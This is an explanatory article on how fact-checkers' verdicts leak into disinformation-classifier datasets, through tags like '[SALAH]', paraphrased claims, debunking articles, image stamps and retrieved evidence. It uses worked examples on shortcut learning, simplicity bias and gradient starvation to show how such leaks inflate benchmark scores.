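# Disinformation classifiers and leaked fact-check verdicts

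## What is a disinformation classifier, and what does it mean for a verdict to leak?

A disinformation classifier is a computer program that reads a piece of text, such as a politician's statement, a social media post or a news article, and labels it, usually as "disinformation" or "legitimate". Researchers build these programs because false stories appear faster than people can check them, and they hope software can help moderate what circulates online. The program learns its rules from thousands of labelled examples. Most of those labels originally come from fact-checking organisations such as PolitiFact and Snopes, which investigate public claims and publish a verdict on each, for example "false" or "mostly true".

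This dependence on fact-checkers causes a problem because the text that researchers collect from them often still contains the verdict. A program trained on such text can score very well by spotting the word "false" while learning almost nothing about the claims.

### What the labels stand for

The European Commission's *Online disinformation* defines disinformation as false or misleading content spread to deceive or for economic or political gain. Misinformation can be just as false, but the people who share it mean no harm. Claire Wardle and Hossein Derakhshan made a similar distinction in a report for the Council of Europe. According to the Council's summary of that report in *Tackling disinformation in the global media environment*, people who spread disinformation know that it is false.

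So the difference lies in intent, which a text rarely shows. The European Digital Media Observatory, a research and fact-checking network, concedes in *Defining Disinformation across EU and VLOP Policies* (2024) that telling deliberate from accidental deception is often hard and sometimes impossible. The datasets mostly don't address this problem. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2024) note in *Yesterday's News* that most definitions require an intent to deceive, yet some datasets use false stories that volunteers wrote on request. Fact-checkers rule on whether a claim is true, so a classifier that learns from their rulings is a falsehood classifier, even if it is called a disinformation classifier. Its false class contains the examples labelled as disinformation, and its true class contains those labelled as legitimate.

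### Where the labels come from

A professional needs several hours or even days to check a claim properly, according to *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021). The survey's example is Donald Trump's statement in a 2020 debate that he had brought back 700,000 manufacturing jobs and that Obama and Biden had brought back nothing. To rule on it, a journalist has to find job figures for two presidencies, decide which sources to believe and choose a fair starting date for the comparison. PolitiFact found a gain of about 450,000 before the pandemic and ruled the statement false.

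Few research groups can afford ten thousand checks like that one, so researchers reuse existing checks. LIAR, one of the best-known datasets, contains 12,836 short statements, each rated on PolitiFact's six-grade scale of truthfulness. MultiFC contains 36,534 claims from many fact-checking sites, whose rating scales have between 2 and 27 verdicts.

The label can attach to a single claim, a whole article or a publisher, and Verhoeven and colleagues describe the drawbacks of each choice. Labels on claims, as in LIAR, are the most exact, but they take the most work and separate the claim from its context. A single label for a whole article is less exact, since the article may contain twenty true sentences and one blatant lie. Some datasets, including the PolitiFact part of FakeNewsNet, even apply the verdict on one claim to the entire article that makes it. Publisher labels take by far the least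 work, because every article inherits the rating of the outlet that printed it. Verhoeven and colleagues could label 4.2 million articles this way from the ratings of 488 publishers, and they accept that some of those labels are wrong, since unreliable outlets also print accurate stories.

Fact-checkers also spend most of their time on claims that look suspicious, so they supply many false examples and few true ones. Dataset builders commonly fill the gap with articles from a handful of mainstream publishers. The two classes then come from different sources, and fact-checkers have reviewed only the false one.

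### What the classifier reads

A content-only classifier uses only the text of the statement or article. Several early systems worked this way, but Guo and colleagues object that surface patterns in a claim cannot expose a well-written falsehood. An evidence-based classifier also uses documents about the claim. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) describes a simplified design in which a retriever picks the most relevant documents from a large collection. A verifier then compares the claim with these documents and labels it as supported, refuted or lacking enough evidence.

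For *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation* (2024), Thibault, Tian and colleagues had eight experts review 1,230 claims from 29 datasets and an AI annotator review 8,700. All nine annotators agreed that at least half of the claims are impossible to assess without searching for evidence, which suggests a limit on what a content-only classifier can achieve. Many claims leave out who was speaking, when, or about what.

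### Training, testing and scoring

The simplest text classifier in common use is logistic regression. It keeps a weight for every word in its vocabulary. Given a text, it adds up the weights of the words that occur, adds a constant, and squeezes the total z into a probability between 0 and 1:

P(disinformation) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training adjusts the weights until these probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. Large neural networks compute something far more elaborate from the text, but training also adjusts their weights to fit the labels.

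A model could do well on its own training examples by memorising them. Researchers therefore set some examples aside before training, and score the model only on those. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, followed this routine with ISOT, a widely used corpus of real articles from the Reuters news agency and fake ones from outlets that fact-checking organisations had flagged. After cleaning, 27,177 articles went into training, 3,883 served to choose between models and 7,766 formed the test set. The chosen model got these results on the test set:

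| | Model answers "fake" | Model answers "real" |
|---|---|---|
| Fake article | 3,536 | 44 |
| Real article | 24 | 4,162 |

Accuracy is the share of correct answers (7,698 of 7,766, or 99.1%). Precision is the share of articles flagged by the model that were really fake (3,536 of 3,560, or 99.3%). Recall is the share of fake articles that the model flagged (3,536 of 3,580, or 98.8%). The F1 score, here 0.990, combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). F1 is low whenever either precision or recall is low, so a model cannot get a high score by flagging everything or almost nothing.

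Accuracy is misleading when one class is rare. In another of Verma's test sets, only 11.9% of the articles are fake, so a program that always answered "real" would be 88.1% accurate but catch no fakes. Its F1 would be 0.94 for the true class and 0 for the false class. Its macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores of all classes, would be only 0.47. Trained classifiers can also perform much worse on one class than the other. A neural network that Verhoeven and colleagues trained on their millions of articles reached an F1 of 0.86 on reliable articles and only 0.57 on unreliable ones.

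### Leakage

All these scores are valid only if the model had no improper help. *Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman and colleagues, 2012) gives the standard account of such help and defines leakage as the introduction of information about the target (the thing to predict) that the model should not legitimately have. For a classifier intended for real use, the practical test is whether that information would be available when the classifier is in use.

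Claudia Perlich, who co-wrote the paper, gives an example in an interview, Data Skeptic's *Predictive Models on Random Data*. In a competition to detect breast cancer from medical images, her team found that adding the patients' ID numbers improved the predictions by about thirty percent. ID numbers should be unrelated to cancer, but the organisers had pooled patients from several sites, each with its own range of numbers. The sites included a screening centre with little cancer and a treatment centre with a lot of it. The model had learned to use the ID numbers to identify where patients came from, which would be useless at a new hospital.

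Leakage can come through the features, which are the information the model reads about each example, or through the examples themselves, when the same item is in both the training set and the test set. The ISOT corpus has both problems. Each article has a subject field, and the fake and real articles share no subject values. Verma trained a model on that field alone, and it reached an F1 of 1.000. Unless duplicates are removed, 1,739 of the 8,978 test articles (19.4%) also appear word for word in the training set. Verhoeven and colleagues found the same problem in a larger dataset, with about 1.5 million duplicates among 6.7 million articles.

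Duplicates inflate test scores less than one might expect. Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, copied a fifth of the test examples into the training data of eight mostly small datasets, all of them numbers rather than text. This raised ROC-AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, by 1.5 percentage points on average. In ISOT, removing the duplicates lowered F1 by 0.7 points. A feature that reveals the label can inflate scores much more, as the subject field shows.

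A leaked verdict is a leaking feature because the classifier is supposed to judge claims that nobody has checked yet, and a fact-checker needs hours or days to reach a verdict. If a verdict already exists, there is little left to predict. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, cite a medical study with the same flaw. It predicted high blood pressure partly from whether the patient was taking drugs for it.

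A verdict can also reach an evidence-based classifier through the retrieved documents. *Recon, Answer, Verify* (2025) reports this in its own dataset of 3,000 PolitiFact claims, where the evidence sometimes includes the fact-checker's later analysis or the label itself. Facts that merely came to light after the claim are not leaked verdicts, and *RAEGNet* (2026), a system for detecting fake news from text and images, keeps them as legitimate evidence while filtering out explicit verdicts.

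Leakage is common beyond this field. Kapoor and Narayanan gathered reviews from 17 scientific fields and counted 294 papers with leakage. By May 2024, their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields. They suspect this is a vast underestimate, because in many fields a systematic search finds leakage in most of the studies sampled (*Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*). Misinformation detection is not among the 30 fields, but that may only mean that nobody had submitted a count.

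### One claim, with and without its verdict

Take an invented claim as a dataset might store it:

> The mayor of Eastbrook sold the town's water supply to a casino. (False)

And the same claim as a reader would meet it online:

> The mayor of Eastbrook sold the town's water supply to a casino.

Suppose a logistic regression is trained on thousands of examples in which "(False)" follows only debunked claims. The tag predicts the label better than any other word, so it gets a large weight, say 5. If the weights of the other words in a claim, plus the constant, add up to 0.2, the predicted probability of disinformation is 55% without the tag. With the tag, the total is 5.2 and the probability is above 99%. Adding the tag to a harmless sentence about the mayor opening a library raises its total from −1.5 to 3.5, which gives a 97% probability that the library story is disinformation.

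Testing doesn't normally reveal this leak, because researchers draw the test set at random from the same collection as the training set, so it carries the same tags. Suppose a test set has 1,000 statements, half of them false, and 450 of the 500 false ones carry a tag, which is a tag coverage of 90%. A model that flags only the tagged statements would have perfect precision, 90% recall, an F1 of 0.95 and 95% accuracy. If the tags were removed, the model would flag nothing. Recall and F1 would fall to zero, and accuracy would fall to 50% because the model would treat every statement as true.

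Verma distinguishes two error rates. A held-out test estimates how often the model errs on text that resembles the dataset, but a user cares how often it errs on the text it will meet in use. The two rates agree only if the two kinds of text are alike. Using a bigger model or a larger sample of the same data does not fix this. Cross-validation, in which researchers repeat the split several times so that each part of the data serves once as the test set, does not help either, because every part contains the tags. In Perlich's words, the test set "has the exact same problem". *On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2023) gives an example from radiology, in which a model that learns from doctors' notes on each scan does very well in cross-validation, but the notes will not exist when the model has to work without the doctors.

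An accuracy score that is too high for the task can suggest a leak. If half the claims in a balanced dataset are impossible to judge without outside evidence, a content-only classifier that guessed on those and got all the rest right would be about 75% accurate. Topic and speaker may provide legitimate clues that raise the figure a little. At 95%, the more likely explanation is that something in the text reveals the verdicts.

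## In what forms do fact-checkers' verdicts enter the data?

The "(False)" after the Eastbrook claim is the easiest kind of verdict cue to find, because it is separate from the claim and can be deleted without changing it. Other cues are harder to separate from the text. In some datasets, fact-checkers wrote every sentence of the "false" examples, and in others, the debunking language appears in the "true" examples. Fact-checkers write for readers who need to see quickly that a story is false, so researchers who copy their pages unintentionally copy the verdict too.

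### Tags on the claim

TurnBackHoax is an Indonesian website run by the fact-checking organisation MAFINDO. Its headlines often open with the verdict in square brackets. Yudanto, Qonita and colleagues (2026), in *Headline-Based Indonesian Political Misinformation Classification*, collected headlines from the site in May 2026, including this one:

> [SALAH] Video "Tank Israel Diserang Pejuang Lebanon"

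"Salah" is Indonesian for "wrong", and the quoted part means "Israeli tank attacked by Lebanese fighters". Other entries carry "[misinformasi]" instead. All 2,540 false-class headlines come from TurnBackHoax, while the 2,592 true-class headlines come from the politics pages of DetikNews, an ordinary news site with no reason to tag its stories. A program that only looked for an opening bracket would probably classify most of the raw headlines correctly. Before training, Yudanto and colleagues deleted the tags and the Indonesian words for "post", "account", "shared" and "archive", which fact-checkers use to describe where a claim circulated.

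MAFINDO itself adds the tag, presumably for people who see only the headline in a search result or a social media feed. The practice dates back to at least 2019. In an application published that year by the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN, 2019), MAFINDO listed a fact-check whose web address begins with "salah", and such addresses usually copy the headline. The wording may vary across the site, however, because the database also holds checks made with partners, including 24 online media outlets and the communications ministry's anti-hoax team, according to MAFINDO's report on the hoaxes of 2020, *Laporan Pemetaan HOAKs 2020 di Indonesia* (2022).

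Tags also appear in data from outside Indonesia. The sources behind *PolyTruth* (2025), a multilingual dataset, sometimes append "(False)" or "(Hoax)" to a statement. The hoaxes had no such tags when they circulated on WhatsApp or Facebook, and new hoaxes won't have them either.

### The fact-checker's wording of the claim

Many datasets store a claim as the fact-checker summarised it. The summary can then include the verdict in its wording, as in "There is no evidence that the mayor of Eastbrook sold the town's water supply". This sentence has no separate tag to delete, and cutting its first five words turns a correct statement into the false claim.

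In milder cases, the text describes a rumour without giving a verdict on it. *Text Summarization and Temporal Learning Models Applied to Portuguese Fake News Detection* (Garcia, Paiola and colleagues, 2024) presents FakeRecogna 2.0, a large Brazilian dataset, and includes one of its fake examples. In English, the example begins "Posts on social media use data from a Brazilian study to accuse researchers" of plotting against chloroquine as a covid-19 treatment. People spreading the rumour would simply accuse the researchers, not describe posts that do. The sentence is probably an accurate description of what people were posting, yet it is labelled "fake". A classifier can learn from it to treat the phrase "posts on social media" as a sign of disinformation.

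A fact-checker's paraphrase of a claim doesn't have to reveal the verdict. Shahi and Nandini (2020), in *FakeCovid*, quote two fact-checkers' titles for the same rumour, neither of which hints that the story is false. In one, Vladimir Putin lets lions loose in the streets, and the other reads "Russia released 500 lions to ensure people would stay inside houses".

Fact-checkers paraphrase because a rumour may circulate in dozens of versions, or as a video with no sentence to quote. Some enter their summaries in ClaimReview, a data format that passes fact-checks to search engines and has a separate field for the rating. The 1,309 Brazilian claims in *FACTCK.BR* come from ClaimReview. Because the rating has its own field, fact-checkers have less need to repeat it in the summary, but they can still write "no evidence that" in the claim field. The text a classifier is given in use would have the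 rumour's own wording, without the verdict or the reporting phrases.

### The debunking article as the false example

Some datasets go further and store the fact-checker's article as the example of disinformation. To build FakeCovid, Shahi and Nandini each week took the lists of covid-19 fact-checks kept by Snopes and by Poynter, the journalism institute that runs IFCN. They followed each link to the fact-checker's own site, used a program to copy the text of the page, and took the fact-checker's rating as the label. The dataset contains 5,182 articles from 92 fact-checking sites in 40 languages, and "fact check" is among the most prominent terms in them.

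Both of FakeCovid's classes consist of fact-checks, with 4,132 articles rated false and 1,050 given any of 22 other ratings. So the words "fact check" alone should not separate the classes, but the ruling stated in each article could. Shahi and Nandini's classifier reached an F1 of only 0.76 on the English part, which suggests that it made limited use of such rulings, if its input included them at all. They do not specify whether the input was titles, article text or both. They hoped the classifier would help fact-checkers with early screening, which happens before anyone has written a fact-check.

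The first version of *FakeRecogna* (Garcia, Afonso and Papa, 2022) has 5,951 false examples from six fact-checking sites, 2,605 of them from Boatos.org (*boatos* means "rumours"), and an equal number of true examples from news portals and the Brazilian health ministry. Version 2.0 has 26,400 false examples from nine fact-checking agencies, with Boatos.org again the largest source. Only the false class comes from fact-checkers, so anything typical of their prose separates the classes, even where the ruling itself is missing.

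Garcia and Paiola's team call these texts "fake news articles", although their crawlers found them on the pages of organisations that debunk fake news. One sentence about preprocessing mentions removing the verdict words "enganoso" (misleading), "boato" and "#fake" to prevent bias, but it is unclear whether the team removed them or decided to stop removing them. Either way, the words were common enough in the collected text for the team to worry about them.

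TurnBackHoax's article pages pose the same problem. Riadi, Indriani and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Temporal Generalization of IndoBERT for Indonesian Hoax News Classification*, describe the entries as complete fact-checking narratives that include the original context. They cut each entry down to the hoax claim before training and took their examples of true news from CNBC Indonesia. Yudanto and colleagues avoided article text because preliminary runs on full articles had scored substantially higher than runs on headlines, which they treated as a warning.

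Fact-checkers state the ruling in these articles because the articles are written to deliver it. Researchers use the text because it is public and already labelled, while the original post may be gone or in a private chat. Still, the articles often provide a route to the original post. In FakeCovid, 1,990 of the articles (38.4%) contain a Facebook link and 916 contain a Twitter link.

Other datasets do contain the original messages. Gomes, Garcia and Galvão Filho (2025), in *Portuguese Automated Fact-checking*, excluded every dataset made up solely of fact-checking reports and still found three public ones with at least 1,000 examples: one of news articles, one of messages from 236 public WhatsApp groups, and one of posts on X. A classifier that screens social media will have to process text of this sort. If a debunking article appears there, a model trained on FakeRecogna might well flag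 this correction as disinformation.

### Justifications and retrieved evidence

The evidence can reveal the verdict even when the claim does not, as in the PolitiFact data of *Recon, Answer, Verify*. Some of that evidence defines the grade without naming it, which is easy to overlook. PolitiFact has a standard definition for each grade, so the definition of "half true" is enough to identify the grade.

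Justification fields carry the same risk because they are written to explain the verdict. Delucis, Fraga and colleagues, in *Automated Fact-Checking in Brazilian Portuguese*, translated AVeriTeC, a dataset of 4,568 claims from 50 fact-checking organisations. Each claim comes with questions and answers about the evidence and a written justification of the verdict. Their classifiers took as input the claim, the questions and, in one setting, the answers. Adding the justification would have included an explanation of the verdict in the input. Delucis and colleagues criticise FACTCK.BR for omitting the fact-checker's free-text reasoning, which leaves models without explicit evidence to learn from. This criticism is fair if the aim is to teach a model to reason from evidence, but for a classifier that must judge unchecked claims, the omission is a safeguard because the reasoning would often end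 with the verdict.

Evidence from a web search can include the verdict because a fact-check is often the best match for the claim. How often this happens depends on where the claims came from. Gomes and colleagues ran their three datasets through Google's search tool for fact-checks, which returned results for 58.8% of the X posts, 5.0% of the WhatsApp messages and 0.9% of the news articles. The rate is so high for the X dataset because its creators started from claims that fact-checkers had already reviewed. Ordinary web searches for the 1,404 X posts also returned fact-checks, including 154 from the news agency AFP.

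The most direct source of verdicts is fact-checkers' own pages, which *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) removes. Other pages repeat the verdict, so the filter in *RAEGNet* also looks for expressions such as "rumor", "fake news" and "debunked", along with their Chinese equivalents. A further stage looks for pages that settle the claim without these words, for example by quoting an authority's final statement on it.

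In real use, an old rumour that resurfaces may already have been fact-checked, and a system that finds the fact-check is working as intended. However, high scores on such rumours don't show how well the system will handle new ones.

### Stamps on images

Fact-checkers often print "FALSE" or a red cross over a misleading picture so that nobody can take a clean copy from their site and spread it again. Researchers who collect pictures from debunking pages get the stamped versions, and a classifier trained on them can learn to detect the stamp. Searching the text for verdict words will not reveal the problem, since the stamp is part of the picture.

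The hoax image that people share doesn't have the fact-checker's stamp. If a stamped copy appears on social media, someone is probably passing on the fact-checker's warning. A classifier that had learned to detect the stamp would flag that warning but not the original hoax.

### Replies and comments

Some classifiers use both a post and the replies to it. In RumourEval, a 2017 research competition, systems sorted replies to rumours on Twitter by whether they supported, denied, questioned or merely commented on the rumour. A reply such as "this is fake" gives a classifier a lot of information, and a reply that links to a Snopes article gives it the fact-checker's verdict.

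Ordinary users write these replies to warn others or to win an argument. Many reply before any fact-checker has ruled, and a classifier may legitimately use those replies because they are individual opinions. The date when the researcher collected the thread matters because a thread saved a year later includes everything people wrote after the fact-check came out, while a moderation system has to decide using replies from the first few minutes or hours.

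### Debunking language in the true class

In the forms described so far, debunking language points to the false class, but it can also point to the true class, because a debunk is itself accurate. *Indonesia's Fake News Detection using Transformer Network* (Awalina, Fawaid and colleagues, 2021) took both classes from TurnBackHoax, using 683 items from its "Hoax" category and 433 from "Benar" ("true"), and added two existing datasets. The paper's printed example of valid news warns readers about a chain message that recommends pricking a stroke patient's fingertips until they bleed. It tells them not to accept the advice uncritically, and then brings in a doctor. A classifier trained on many such texts could learn to treat a warning about a chain message as a sign of truth.

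Two datasets built from EUvsDisinfo, an EU project that debunks pro-Kremlin disinformation, include debunks or related material among their true examples. The simpler one, *Euvsdisinfo dataset*, pairs 14,497 cases of disinformation with their "disproofs", which it labels as information. Training a classifier on these pairs teaches it to tell false stories from their rebuttals.

In *EUvsDisinfo*, Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2024) built the other dataset from the links on the project's debunking pages. One part of each page links to the articles that spread the false story, and these became the false class. The true class came from the response section, where the project cites sources against the story, which can be news reports, official documents or other fact-checks. To check that these sources included no disinformation, Leite and colleagues labelled 350 links from 30 pages by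 hand. Every link that had looked suspicious led to another debunk, by EUvsDisinfo or by groups such as Bellingcat and StopFake.

They then filtered out most of the fact-checks. Of 35,839 collected articles, they removed 12,875 whose web domains did not belong to news outlets, including domains in the "Fact-checker" category. They removed another 4,048 that were error messages, paywalls or very short texts. Finally, they removed 667 that EUvsDisinfo had cited with phrases such as "See earlier disinformation cases". That left 18,249 articles, 7,567 of them in the true class.

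Most articles from specialised fact-checking sites should therefore be gone from the data, but some fact-checks by ordinary news outlets probably remain. Reuters, the BBC and Deutsche Welle are among the five largest sources of the true class, and all three publish fact-checks on their own sites, which a filter by domain does not remove. The data record, *EUvsDisinfo* (2024), lists the URL of every article, so anyone could count the fact-checks.

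Even if it contained no fact-checks, this true class would be unusual, because it consists of articles that EUvsDisinfo cited to disprove something. Most legitimate news, such as a report on a flood or a football match, doesn't disprove anything, so this dataset may give a classifier few examples of it.

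## Why does a model learn the verdict tag instead of the claim?

If a "(False)" tag predicts the labels better than the claim does, relying on the tag is the right solution for that dataset, even if it is useless elsewhere. Models can also learn the tag instead of the claim when both predict the labels equally well, because the tag is easier to learn.

### A worked example

Suppose a dataset has 5,000 false statements and 5,000 true ones. Tag coverage is 60%, so 3,000 of the false statements end in "(False)", while none of the true ones carry a tag. Suppose also that the wording makes 70% of the false statements look false, but also 30% of the true ones. A model that used only the wording would then be right 70% of the time.

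The tagged statements are easy, since all of them are false. That leaves 7,000 untagged statements:

| Untagged statements | Actually false | Actually true |
|---|---|---|
| Look false | 1,400 | 1,500 |
| Look true | 600 | 3,500 |
| Total | 2,000 | 5,000 |

True statements outnumber false ones by 2.5 to 1 among the untagged statements. Even an untagged statement that looks false is more likely to be true, with odds of 2.5 × 0.3/0.7 = 1.07. The most accurate rule therefore labels every untagged statement "true", whatever its wording. It gets 8,000 of the 10,000 statements right, or 80%. Using the content signal on the untagged statements instead would get 7,900 right.

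In use, new claims have no tags. If half of them are false, the rule that scored 80% on the benchmark would be 50% accurate and catch none of the false claims. The rule that scored 79% would be 70% accurate and catch 70% of them.

Now lower the tag coverage to 50%. The untagged group has 2,500 false statements, of which 1,750 look false, against the same 1,500 true statements that look false. It now pays to follow the content:

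| Tag coverage | Best rule for untagged statements | Accuracy on the benchmark | Accuracy on untagged text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Follow the content | 77.5% | 70% |
| 60% | Always answer "true" | 80% | 50% |

Anyone choosing between these two classifiers by their benchmark scores would pick the useless one.

The switch happens at a coverage between these two. Call the coverage c. Among untagged statements that look false, the number of false ones is proportional to 0.7 × (1 − c) and the number of true ones to 0.3. The content is worth following only if

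0.7 × (1 − c) > 0.3, which means c < 4/7, or about 57%.

For a content signal that is right with probability a, the threshold is 2 − 1/a. A signal that is right 90% of the time stays useful up to a coverage of 89%, but one that is right 60% of the time stays useful only up to 33%. Many claims can't be judged without outside evidence, so a content-only classifier may well be closer to the second case.

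The problem arises because a missing tag becomes evidence of truth. At 60% coverage, every true statement lacks a tag but only 40% of the false ones do, so a missing tag multiplies the odds of truth by 1/0.4 = 2.5. Suspicious wording multiplies the odds of falsehood by only 0.7/0.3 = 2.33. The inference from a missing tag is correct within the dataset but not for new claims, which lack tags whether they are true or false.

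People also take a missing warning as a sign that a headline is true. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) showed 5,271 Americans 24 headlines, half of them false. One group saw a "disputed" warning on six of the false headlines and rated the other false headlines as slightly more accurate than a control group that saw no warnings did (0.229 against 0.220 on a scale from 0 to 1). The effect was small, perhaps because many participants overlooked the warnings. A second experiment measured willingness to share headlines. There, the effect disappeared when most of the true headlines carried a "TRUE" stamp, since a missing stamp then suggested only that nobody had checked the headline.

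The same change would help in the worked example. If 60% of the true statements ended in "(True)", the untagged group would contain 2,000 statements of each class, and the best rule for that group would be to follow the content. The benchmark score would be even more inflated, at 88%, but accuracy on untagged text would be 70%.

Radiology has a close parallel to the verdict tag. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, so a drain on an X-ray usually means someone has already made the diagnosis. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), most of the collapsed-lung images show a drain, and the classifier did far worse on the patients without one, who are the ones still at risk. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) cites a classifier with an overall ROC-AUC of 0.87, which scored 0.94 on cases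 with drains and 0.77 on cases without.

### Shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, such as real-world use. "Shortcut" can also mean the feature the rule relies on, which here is the verdict tag.

In one experiment, a small network had to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars appeared only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but fell to random guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned their positions. A rule based on shape would also have fitted the training pictures, and so would one that counted white pixels, because the moons were smaller. Nothing in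 the data indicated that shape was the intended rule.

Unlike in the worked example, shape alone was enough to classify every picture of stars and moons, so the network gained no accuracy by using position. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) points out that explanations of shortcut learning usually assume that the shortcut improves predictions on the training data. A tag at 60% coverage does improve them, and any good learner will find it. But models also take shortcuts that don't improve those predictions, and the explanation for these shortcuts has to come from the training process.

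### What happens to the weights

Lecture slides from the University of Illinois give the rule by which logistic regression learns. Each example contributes the following amount to the gradient of a weight:

(predicted probability − label) × feature

The label is 1 for a false statement and 0 for a true one, and each word's feature is 1 if the word occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Training repeatedly adjusts each word's weight by a small step that sums contributions from all the examples. An example contributes only to the weights of words it contains, in proportion to the model's error on it.

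At the start, all weights are zero and the model gives every statement a probability of 0.5. Each of the 3,000 tagged statements pushes the tag's weight up by 0.5, for a total of 1,500. If a word such as "secretly" occurs in 100 false statements and 50 true ones, the total push on its weight is 100 × 0.5 − 50 × 0.5 = 25, so the tag's weight initially grows 60 times as fast.

Once the tag has a large weight, the tagged statements contribute almost nothing more to training. In the earlier Eastbrook example, the model's error on the claim was 0.45 without the tag and about 0.005 with it, so the sentence changes the weights of "mayor" and "casino" some 80 times less than it would without the tag. The tag's own weight also grows more slowly by then, but it is already large enough to decide the answer.

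At 60% coverage, 2,000 false statements are still untagged, which is plenty for learning a single clue about content. A logistic regression trained for long enough on the worked example would give untagged statements that look false a 48% probability of being false, and those that look true a 15% probability. Both are below 50%, so the model labels every untagged statement "true", but it still ranks the ones that look false as more likely to be false. Someone who knew about the problem could move the cutoff to 40% and get the 70% accuracy back.

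The content of a statement is much harder to learn than the verdict tag, because it involves thousands of words and word combinations, most of them rare. If 95% of the false statements carry the tag, the model would have to learn these from the 250 that don't. If all of them carry it, the tag separates the classes perfectly, so errors shrink on both true and false statements and the content weights may never develop properly.

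### Simplicity bias

Training tends to steer neural networks towards simple rules, which is called simplicity bias. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measure a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature. A verdict tag needs only one, between present and absent, while working out whether a mayor could have sold a town's water supply to a casino presumably needs many.

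In one experiment, each image had a handwritten digit in one half and a photograph in the other. Zeros always came with cars and ones with trucks, so either half was enough to predict the label. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy, and all of them used only the digit. Shuffling the photographs at random didn't change their answers. A network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4%, so they weren't too difficult to learn from.

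In another experiment, the simple feature could predict only 95% of the labels, while each of several complex features could predict all of them. The networks still relied on the simple feature alone and reached about 95% accuracy on the test set. When Shah and colleagues removed the simple feature, the same kinds of network learned the complex features from the same number of examples and reached 100%.

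These datasets are artificial, and Shah and colleagues only conjecture that their conclusions hold more widely. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) re-examines the digits and photographs and finds that the networks' top-ranked components do respond to the photographs. So a network may learn something about the harder feature even when its answers don't depend on it.

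*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a model can extract it from the input. In the paper's synthetic data, networks relied too heavily on a feature that was right 85% of the time, at the expense of one that was right 90% of the time, when the less predictive feature had 64 times the amplitude. Linear models showed little of this bias. A single nonlinear hidden layer was enough to produce it, and adding layers made it worse.

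A tag is highly available because it is the same few characters every time, often in the same position. At 60% coverage it is also more predictive than the content (80% against 70%), so a model can come to rely on it without any bias toward available features. That bias matters more at low coverage. At 30%, a rule based on the tag alone is right only 65% of the time, but a deep network might still give the tag too much weight. Availability and predictivity may also be linked, since *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) finds that a shortcut becomes more available as its correlation with the label rises.

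Frequency may explain part of models' apparent bias towards simple patterns. *Position* (2026) reviews research showing that language models learn word frequencies and common word pairs very early in training, so the real bias may be towards patterns that occur often. In an experiment in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020), duplicating the examples that agreed with a shortcut made networks rely on it more, although the copies contained no new information. The distinction hardly matters for verdict tags, because a tag on 3,000 of 10,000 statements is both simple and frequent.

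### Gradient starvation

The shrinking error on the Eastbrook claim is an instance of gradient starvation. The term comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which used it for frequent features that slow down the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, turned the idea into a definition. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if making feature 1 stronger weakens the trained model's response to feature 2:

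dz₂*/d(s₁²) < 0

Here s₁ is the strength of feature 1, and z₂* is the model's response to feature 2 at the end of training. They proved that this happens when feature 1 is stronger and the two features overlap in the training examples. The proof covers two features in a simplified network whose output is linear in its weights. Hermann and colleagues object that "strength" combines predictivity and availability, so the theorem cannot separate their effects.

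Pezeshki and colleagues also tested ordinary networks. One task was to tell the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9. The colour of each digit matched the label in 80% to 90% of the training pictures but only 10% of the test pictures. Accuracy was 91.1% in training and 23.7% in the test, far below the 50% expected from random guessing. This task doesn't isolate the effect of starvation, because a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong. Shape could therefore predict at most 75% of them, so even an ideal learner would have used colour, the better guide in training, as with the tag at 60% coverage.

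Their experiment with photographs of celebrities is more convincing, because the label was hair colour, which is visible in the photographs. Blond men made up only 0.85% of the training data. The network's accuracy was 94.6% on average but 40.4% on blond men, its worst group, which suggests it had partly learned to recognise gender. A different penalty during training raised accuracy on blond men to 83.2%, so the data contained enough information to do better.

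Pezeshki and colleagues explain the mechanism with a borrowed thought experiment about a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in each position. A network that learns to follow the arrows makes no mistakes on the book, so it has no errors to learn chess from. Verdict tags work like these arrows. Pezeshki and colleagues note that starvation, in which a dominant feature keeps a model from learning others, can also be useful because it may stop the model from fitting weak, accidental patterns. That helps only if the dominant feature is still present when the model is in use.

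*Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) extends the argument to transformers, the type of network behind current language models. If the training error is much more sensitive to syntactic features than to semantic ones, the syntactic features dominate the updates and the model learns meaning more slowly. For the same reason, a model probably learns a fixed tag at the end of a sentence faster than it learns the meaning of the claim.

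### The false statements without a tag

Untagged false statements are exceptions to the rule that a missing tag means "true". They are also the main reason a model would learn anything from the wording, so whether it does depends largely on how it handles them.

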